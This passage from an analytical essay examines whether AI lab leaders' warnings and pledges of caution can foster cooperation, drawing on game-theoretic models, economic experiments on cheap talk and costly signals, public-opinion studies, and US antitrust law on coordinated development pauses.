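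An unworried lab may also see no reason to cooperate. The game above assumes that both labs would prefer mutual caution even if AI were harmless, which may be wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over a whole race, mutual safety is worth 59 points, while mutual unsafe play is worth 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out the player's earnings. The two are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13%. Players who think the risk is lower would turn down a binding agreement to be safe, even if they trusted each other completely.

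In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, described in general terms how disagreement about risk affects cooperation between companies. They pointed out that a less cautious company expects to lose less by not returning a rival's cooperation. A more cautious rival therefore expects less cooperation from it, and also fears more harm if it gets ahead. They recommended correcting the belief that companies can safely ignore safety risks, and publicizing concerns that several companies share.

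Their model replaces the numbers above with general payoffs and finds five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust others to cooperate, expect a good result if everyone does, would lose little by cooperating alone, would gain little by racing alone, and expect a bad result if everyone races. Public statements can affect trust and beliefs about danger, but law and customers can change the payoffs themselves. In the two-lab game, a reliable fine of 1 for going fast would have the same effect on a lab's choice as raising its *d* by 1.

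Askell and colleagues thought that one-off games like this were probably too pessimistic. Real companies interact repeatedly, so a company can punish a rival that cheats and has a reason to build trust early. They added that this advantage shrinks if AI advances so quickly that the race resembles a single round. Warnings about recursive self-improvement could therefore unintentionally discourage cooperation, because a lab that believes AI will soon build its own successors may conclude that there won't be another round in which to reward or punish anyone.

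### Why a promise of caution may prove nothing

A lab could try to raise *q* by announcing that it will be cautious. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in games of this kind, an agreement to be cautious "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). With *d* = 1.5 again, a lab that secretly means to go fast gets 2.5 if its rival is cautious and −1 if its rival is fast, so it wants the rival to be cautious. A lab that means to be cautious wants the same thing. Both kinds of lab will therefore promise caution, and the rival can't tell them apart.

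Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds no one. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for whether to believe such a statement. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. At *d* = 1.5, a promise of caution passes the first test, because a lab that expects a cautious rival gets 3 from caution and 2.5 from speed. It fails the second, as Aumann argued. At *d* = 0.5, it fails both.

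Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's objection seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. A lab that expects its rival to believe its promise of caution has no reason to break it, so a lab would make that promise while planning to race only if it expected not to be believed. Farrell had argued earlier that Aumann's objection is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they speak first. The students in Charness's experiment behaved roughly in line with this distinction. AI labs are often in the first, less favourable position, since a lab may already have paid for the computing power for its next model by the time its chief executive talks about restraint.

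The same problem affects warnings about the danger itself. A lab that privately puts *d* at 0.5 and intends to race gets 3.5 if it frightens its rival into caution, but only 1 if the rival races too. It therefore wants the rival to be afraid whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin describe a comparable case, in which a job applicant wants the better-paid post whatever her ability, so an employer should ignore her claims about her ability.

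They also describe a milder case, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Vague statements can then still carry some information, though precise ones cannot. AI leaders may be closer to this case, because customers and regulators also hear their warnings, and frightening everyone would hurt the lab. If so, it would be reasonable to give some weight to a broad statement that the danger is serious, and to be more suspicious of an exact probability.

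A dismissal is easier to believe than a warning, at least between rivals. No lab in this game benefits from making its competitor less cautious, so a lab that calls the danger imaginary is speaking against its interest. It may be addressing someone else, such as a legislator considering restrictions. But a competitor still has more reason to lower *q* after a dismissal than to raise it after a promise.

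### Signals that cost something

One answer to Aumann is to make the statement expensive for anyone who doesn't mean it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). It defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through, and listed four kinds:

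- Tying hands means making a public commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, for instance by building expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and continue, as when a company submits to long-term verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them through its later behaviour. Investment in more interpretable models is the centre's example.

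Suppose that in the two-lab game, a lab that has promised caution loses *k* in reputation or fines if it then goes fast. The lab does best to be cautious when *q* is at least 2 − *d* − *k*. If *d* is 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the lab cautious whatever its rival does, but if *d* is 0.5, the penalty has to be 1.5. When a company may rewrite its promise at will, *k* is close to zero, and four of the labs have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

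Sunk costs work by showing what kind of lab is spending the money, since money already spent doesn't change what the lab wants to do next. Suppose the rival puts *d* at 1.5 and will be cautious only if it is convinced that the other lab is worried. Convincing the rival raises a worried lab's payoff from −1 to 3, a gain of 4. It raises the payoff of a bluffing lab with *d* = 0.5 from 1 to 3.5, a gain of 2.5. A signal costing 3 would be worth sending for the worried lab but not for the bluffer. However, the worried lab would then spend its whole payoff from mutual caution, and would be better off only because it avoided the race. A few research grants or a small safety team would cost too little to separate the two kinds of lab.

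Anthropic's delay of its first chatbot is the best-known candidate for a costly signal. The company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back. Amodei said on a podcast in 2026, according to NDTV, that he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reported his view that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. A company that didn't believe in the danger would have had little reason to give up that lead, although this is Amodei's own account, years later, of a choice that reflects well on him. The delay may have been good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it did not stop OpenAI, its main rival, from launching ChatGPT.

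### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was also on OpenAI's board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the race to the bottom on safety it may have set off, and praised Anthropic for holding Claude back. Altman reprimanded Toner by email. According to Futurism, citing a New York Times report, he wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer regulator, was investigating the company.

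The board removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the paper's substance had nothing to do with his removal (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She alleged that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that this further damaged their trust in him. At a 2026 trial, witnesses including Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

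Costly signals work only if someone can compare companies and say openly which ones have made sacrifices. In this episode, a chief executive treated such a comparison as a legal danger to his own firm. And if some of a company's directors doubted what its leader told them, a competitor with much less access has even less reason to raise *q* because of what the leader says.

### Why information about rivals can raise the danger

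The two-lab game assumes that the labs are equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams whose capabilities differ. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

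The teams also have a level of enmity towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about capability, as these results from the paper's formulas show.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
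|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning but adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway. Once everybody's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how close the next team is, and cuts safety to stay in front. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but the last row of the table shows that it is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

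A company that warns about the danger of its own technology often also discloses its capabilities and intentions. In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic asked for ways to verify a pause, but it also told rivals how much of its code Claude was writing. The two-lab game can represent this disclosure by raising the prize for racing alone from 4 to 5. Going fast then gains a lab 2 whatever its rival does, and caution is the better choice only if *d* is at least 2. A warning could raise a rival's *d* from 1.5 to 1.8 and still speed it up, if the same evidence convinced the rival that the lead was worth more than it had thought.

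These results don't show that labs should keep quiet. The calculations leave out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The results also suggest that leaders could lower the risk by changing how they talk about competitors. In the five-team case, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when nobody knows anyone's capability. A leader who calls a competitor reckless gives colleagues a reason to think that its victory would be a disaster, which is what high enmity means. By contrast, in a 2018 pledge quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The pledge would have reduced what a careful leader had to fear from OpenAI, but it left OpenAI to decide which projects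 qualified.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can make its rivals more cautious by competing with them. In his account, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy and adopts responsible practices that attract talented people. When recruits join because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

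The two-lab game supports this logic. Suppose that when one lab is cautious and the other is fast, recruits worth *h* move from the fast lab to the cautious one. The threshold falls to 2 − *d* − *h*, just as it does with a penalty for breaking a promise. For a lab with *d* = 0.5, an *h* above 0.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and an *h* above 1.5 makes caution best in every case. This mechanism has an advantage over warnings because it doesn't require the rival to believe in catastrophic risk, only to want good engineers.

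How much the risk of losing researchers influences a company's safety practices depends on what those practices cost. Publishing a safety policy is cheap, so losing a few researchers might be enough to prompt it. Delaying a flagship model for months could cost far more than any recruit is worth. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the related problem of fakeability, meaning how easily a company can signal good conduct without practicing it. For example, a job candidate can see that a company has a safety team, but not whether the team can stop a release.

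Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and growing interest in a practice doesn't mean it has been adopted. There is at least one prominent counterexample. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned, saying that management had not given the team the resources it was promised. He joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team after its key members left. One case can't refute a general tendency, but it suggests how hiring could work against the race to the top. If the most worried researchers gather at one company, the others have fewer people left to argue for caution.

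Taking part in the race can also make it more dangerous. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1, *μ* at 2 and nobody's capability known, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in three. The third team in that model is no more careful than the others, whereas Amodei would say that Anthropic is. His claim holds only if Anthropic's effect on its rivals' caution outweighs its effect on speed, and nobody has measured either effect.

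### What the models leave out

All these models treat a lab as one person with one opinion, but its chief executive, board and researchers may each have a different *d*. Most of the models also classify conduct as either cautious or fast. As Askell and colleagues say of their own model, companies can cooperate by degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, and honestly disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

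A lab's place in the race matters too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses Amodei's September 2026 proposal for pacing using a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. In the pattern of behaviour the paper studies, the firm behind always races. The leader gets ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case they both race. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race permanently. A trailing lab that praises pacing while working at full speed might therefore be sincere, and a call to pause might come too late to work.

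Labs also can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped, as in the assurance game. When they can't reliably observe each other, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. A sincere warning could then do harm, because a lab that admits how much it fears a disaster tells its rivals that it may stop first if they hold out a little longer.

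## What experiments show about promises and cooperation

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the public statements of AI company leaders and measured how rivals responded. Such an experiment would be hard to run because there are only a handful of labs, and they already follow each other's real announcements. The closest controlled evidence comes from games played for small sums of money and from surveys in which people read different messages about AI.

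### Promises between two players

Economists have often tested promises in assurance games. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players each choose whether to cooperate or protect themselves. If both cooperated, each earned 1,000 points. A player who chose protection earned 800 whatever the partner did, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. Some pairs could not communicate. In others, one or both players could first announce a choice, but they did not have to stick to it.

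A player in this game who doesn't intend to cooperate gets 800 whatever the partner does, so has no reason to mislead anyone. Aumann's objection applies when an uncooperative player gains from the partner's trust, and Charness added that incentive. He recruited 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. In one version of his game, both players earned 90 pesetas (about 60 US cents) if both cooperated, and 70 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the partner got 80. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate only if the partner is at least 86% likely to do the same. Players changed partners at random over ten rounds, and one player in each pair could send a written note saying "I intend to play" one option or the other.

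| Experiment | Messages | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, assurance game | None | 0% |
| | From one player | 53% |
| | From both players | 90% |
| Charness, assurance game | None | 16% |
| | From one player, before choosing | 86% |
| | From one player, after choosing | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | From one player, before choosing | 2% |

The figures for Cooper and colleagues cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.

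In Charness's experiment, senders who wrote their notes before choosing promised to cooperate 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. Their partners believed them about as often. Senders who had to choose first still usually promised to cooperate, but 43% of those promises were already false. Two of the six groups in this treatment almost always cooperated and two almost never did, and the strictest statistical test found no significant difference between this treatment and one without messages.

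In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 120 pesetas instead of 90. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept only 7 of those promises. Honesty alone therefore can't explain why people kept their word in the assurance game. They seem to have expected their partners to believe them, which made cooperating more profitable.

This suggests that a promise of caution between two AI labs could have a large effect if both fear the danger enough to prefer mutual restraint, but almost none if either would rather race. A lab that has already bought the computing power for its next model is closer to Charness's 38% treatment than to his 86% treatment.

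Other researchers found a weaker effect. Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose results Charness discusses, let both players send messages in a similar game. Players signalled cooperation 81% of the time. They chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness reran the game with their payoffs and messages from one player, both cooperated in 84% of cases. He could not say whether the difference came from the direction of the messages, the use of paper instead of computers, or the people taking part. If such small details can change the results this much, there is no good reason to expect a chief executive's promise to work 86% of the time.

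A record of past behaviour may persuade people more than a promise does. Feltovich tested this in a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to give money to a partner who can keep all the returns. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see what the partner had done last time, but messages from the partner had little effect. A lab that has dropped an earlier pledge might therefore find it hard to win trust with a new one.

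*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players responded to their rivals' conduct. The 338 participants played companies in a technology race, exchanging no messages but seeing each other's choices after every round. The maximum risk that unsafe development would wipe out a winner's earnings varied, but there was no detectable difference in unsafe play between maximums of 60% and 90%. However, a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of playing unsafe next if the rival had just played unsafe. Falling behind also made unsafe play more likely.

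The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, after both of the study's preregistered predictions had failed. They show associations between players' choices and don't prove that one caused the other. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too. Still, the results give some reason to think that a lab's conduct will influence its competitors more than its estimate of the danger will.

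### Pledges to avert a shared catastrophe

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested promises in groups facing a common threat, without mentioning the climate to participants. The experiment placed 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, each student made a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding pledge of an individual amount.

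In the basic treatment, each member lost €15 unless the group reached a threshold of 150 contributed chips. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the number after everyone had contributed. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

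| Treatment | Average pledge per person | Average contribution per person | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain most of the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else contributes 15 chips. A student who contributes nothing saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in returns from the project and causes a €15 loss, so the student is better off keeping the pledge. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student, and the project returns the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20. An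 expensive chip costs €1, so each student does better to leave the expensive chips to others. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, which would do best if its members bought enough chips to reach 200.

Students who didn't know the threshold proposed an average total of about 166 chips, compared with 150 among those who did, and they pledged slightly more. Between 75 and 82% of them then contributed less than they had pledged. When students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. Alarm about a vague danger could therefore lead labs to make more ambitious promises and to break more of them.

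Leaders of AI labs disagree about both where the danger begins and how great it is. For example, Amodei already wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, while Zuckerberg would have labs adjust once a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. The experiment suggests that disagreement about where the danger begins could damage cooperation more than disagreement about the size of the harm. But the comparison is loose, because the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment all knew the same odds. A lab leader who is confident that the danger is far away has even less reason to slow down now than a student facing a known range.

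Better science could help cooperation even if it left some uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation depends sharply on whether uncertainty is above or below a certain level. With the original game's payoffs, a selfish student gains from buying an expensive chip only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. The range in that game was 100 chips, so halving it would not have been enough. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain tipping point than when they face none.

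Labs might try to solve the problem by agreeing on a limit themselves, such as a score on a test of automated AI research. But slightly exceeding that score would not itself cause a catastrophe, so the agreement would need a separate penalty to replace the threat that made the students keep their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join.

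Some people may not respond to talk under any conditions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in a similar collective-risk game did better when members could share their feelings and expectations. The messages helped cooperative players keep cooperating when the group was falling short, but had no effect on committed free riders.

### How companies differ from students

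AI labs have an advantage over the students in these experiments because they deal with each other repeatedly and under their own names. Charness's players didn't know who their partners were, and he thought reputation might improve coordination outside the laboratory. But repeated dealings can also spread bad behaviour, as when players in the AI race followed a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own.

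Having only a few labs to coordinate is less of an advantage than it seems. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, both groups that failed when the threshold was known did so because one of their ten members contributed far less than promised. A pacing agreement among the leading labs could fail in the same way.

A player in Charness's experiment who trusted the wrong person lost about 40 cents, while a lab that does so could lose its place at the frontier. The players also knew the payoffs and soon learned what everyone had done. Labs can't count on having that information.

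Companies also have lawyers, who tend to make promises less definite. It would be much harder to show that Anthropic had broken its conditional offer to slow down than to show that a student had gone back on "I intend to play B". Unlike the students, a chief executive may also be overruled by investors or a government.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

A leader's warning also reaches voters, officials and researchers, whose reactions could change what the labs do. Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these problems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives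 of using possible future threats to distract from current harm. Many AI safety researchers reply that a society can work on both current and future risks. The dispute affects coordination because labs need outside researchers from both groups, and those who see the warnings as a diversion have less reason to trust the companies issuing them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read no headlines. They then rated AI's potential to cause different outcomes.

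The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the second study, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

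These results count against the claim that warnings make the public care less about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about money and political attention, which are limited. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as serious dangers, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one can't spend the same month on the other. The research using these headlines also did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from someone who sells the product.

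### Warnings, trust and support for regulation

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes experiments that varied the content and source of messages about AI's effect on the environment, using a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Reassurance about catastrophic risk might have the same effects, but people may react differently to a claim about extinction than to one about energy use.

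Warnings of extinction may not move people to act very effectively. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was a weaker theme for mobilising them than harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaign organisations, which have an interest in learning which messages work but also in promoting their own approach.

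Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggested that doom talk could backfire on companies if it encouraged voters to demand regulation. That demand would benefit anyone who wants labs to slow down together. It does exist. In a Quinnipiac poll from October 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *74% of Americans Don't Trust AI Leaders* (2026), 91% of Americans supported safety guardrails. The 74% who distrusted AI leaders may have been reacting to warnings, accidents or something else, since a single poll can't separate the causes.

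Joint promises by companies could weaken demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A later replication, described in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), found no effect in its full sample and an effect of less than two points out of 100 among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. The replication studied the general public, so officials might still be less inclined to seek strict regulation after a joint promise by every major lab.

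## What competition law lets rival labs agree to

A promise between rival companies to hold back a product may break competition law even if its purpose is safety, so companies can't make promises to each other as freely as students in an experiment can.

### How the Sherman Act treats agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that the companies reached an agreement, though it can be informal. A lab that slows down entirely by its own choice hasn't agreed to anything, even if its rivals then do the same.

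Courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI labs. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually automatically illegal, whatever the intentions behind them. Two labs that agreed on a minimum price so that both could afford safety research would still be fixing prices. Restricting output includes limiting the development or release of a product, so a joint pause looks very much like one.

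Courts sometimes make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports teams have to agree on some rules to compete at all. A lab could argue that judges know too little about AI pauses to condemn them automatically. But AI companies, unlike football teams, regularly release models without agreeing on shared rules.

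A lab that misjudges the law could be sued by the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general or private customers. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the prospect of years in court could deter a lab from making an agreement that a judge would eventually have upheld.

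### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

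The labs make a similar argument for pacing when they say that competition pushes each company to take risks with other people's safety. A court might therefore refuse to count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit, even under the rule of reason. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling might also prevent government agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The expert worried that if safety could excuse a restraint, other social goals soon would too.

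Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mostly in scale. Labs would probably do better to argue for commercial benefits, for example that common tests give customers products they can trust. That argument supports shared testing much better than it supports an agreement not to release anything.

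### A scheme for pausing together

The most developed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
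4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

The main legal difficulty is the third step, where one lab's failed test stops another lab's product. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to do this, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What the labs do | Exposure under section 1 |
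|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | They contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, with a serious risk of automatic illegality |
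| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders them to pause | None |

The shared auditor is easier to defend if it is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. The labs could then argue for review under the rule of reason, but they would still have promised to stop if a competitor's model failed.

Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, a duty to report failures, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work but also help prove that an agreement exists. Voluntary pausing avoids the legal problem by leaving these features out, but without them a lab has little assurance that its rivals will stop.

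### Sharing findings and testing rivals' models

Publishing a safety finding carries about as little legal risk as voluntary pausing, since the lab acts alone. If labs agree to exchange findings privately, section 1 could apply, but Felstead thinks most such exchanges would probably survive under the rule of reason. The danger is that they might also share commercial information. A report on an unreleased model could reveal its release date or capabilities, and competitors could use that to compete less hard. Labs can reduce the risk by leaving out prices, release dates and product plans.

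Testing a rival's model is somewhat riskier because it requires closer contact. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used publicly available ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. This is a guess, and the need to protect trade secrets would be enough to explain the choice.

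Labs that only test each other's models remain free to release their own. If each also promised to delay a release until the other was satisfied, the arrangement would resemble the shared auditor, but a court would probably find it harder to accept because the auditor would be a competitor.

Joint research has some legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to organisations that develop standards. If the participants notify the government, they can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks jointly designed safety tests would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably wouldn't cover a development pause.

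### Public offers as evidence of an agreement

A public offer to slow down isn't an agreement on its own. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did, it could set out its conditions without meeting a competitor. Rivals could decide independently how to respond, and regulators could read the full statement. A private meeting on the same subject would have been harder to justify, because cartel investigators look for secret talks about holding back products.

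Felstead cites the American case *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the principle that tacit coordination, in which competitors watch each other and behave alike, does not violate section 1. But the FTC can act under a separate law that bans unfair methods of competition even without an agreement. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting a competitor to collude, and the company settled. Its chief executive had used a public call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war.

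Anthropic's offer was similarly conditional, but it concerned safety instead of prices, and Anthropic promised to involve policymakers, which would help its defence. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead, raises a related problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead notes that it would presumably need the other lab's consent to help. The pledge might then become an agreement to restrict output.

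Plaintiffs can use labs' public statements to allege an agreement between them, as they did after the labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on executives' statements and press reports.

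The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs don't claim in the complaint that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

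In the essay that prompted the endorsements, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The complaint cites Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

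An obvious weakness in the case is that supporting a slower pace in general is different from agreeing on when to stop or how much to slow down. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a later statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But he described that work as cooperation on safety, and he didn't mention SpaceXAI.

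Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage specific offers. A rival learns more from an offer with clear conditions than from a general statement of concern, but such an offer is also more useful to a plaintiff. Competition law may therefore push leaders towards general statements, which rivals have the least reason to believe.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

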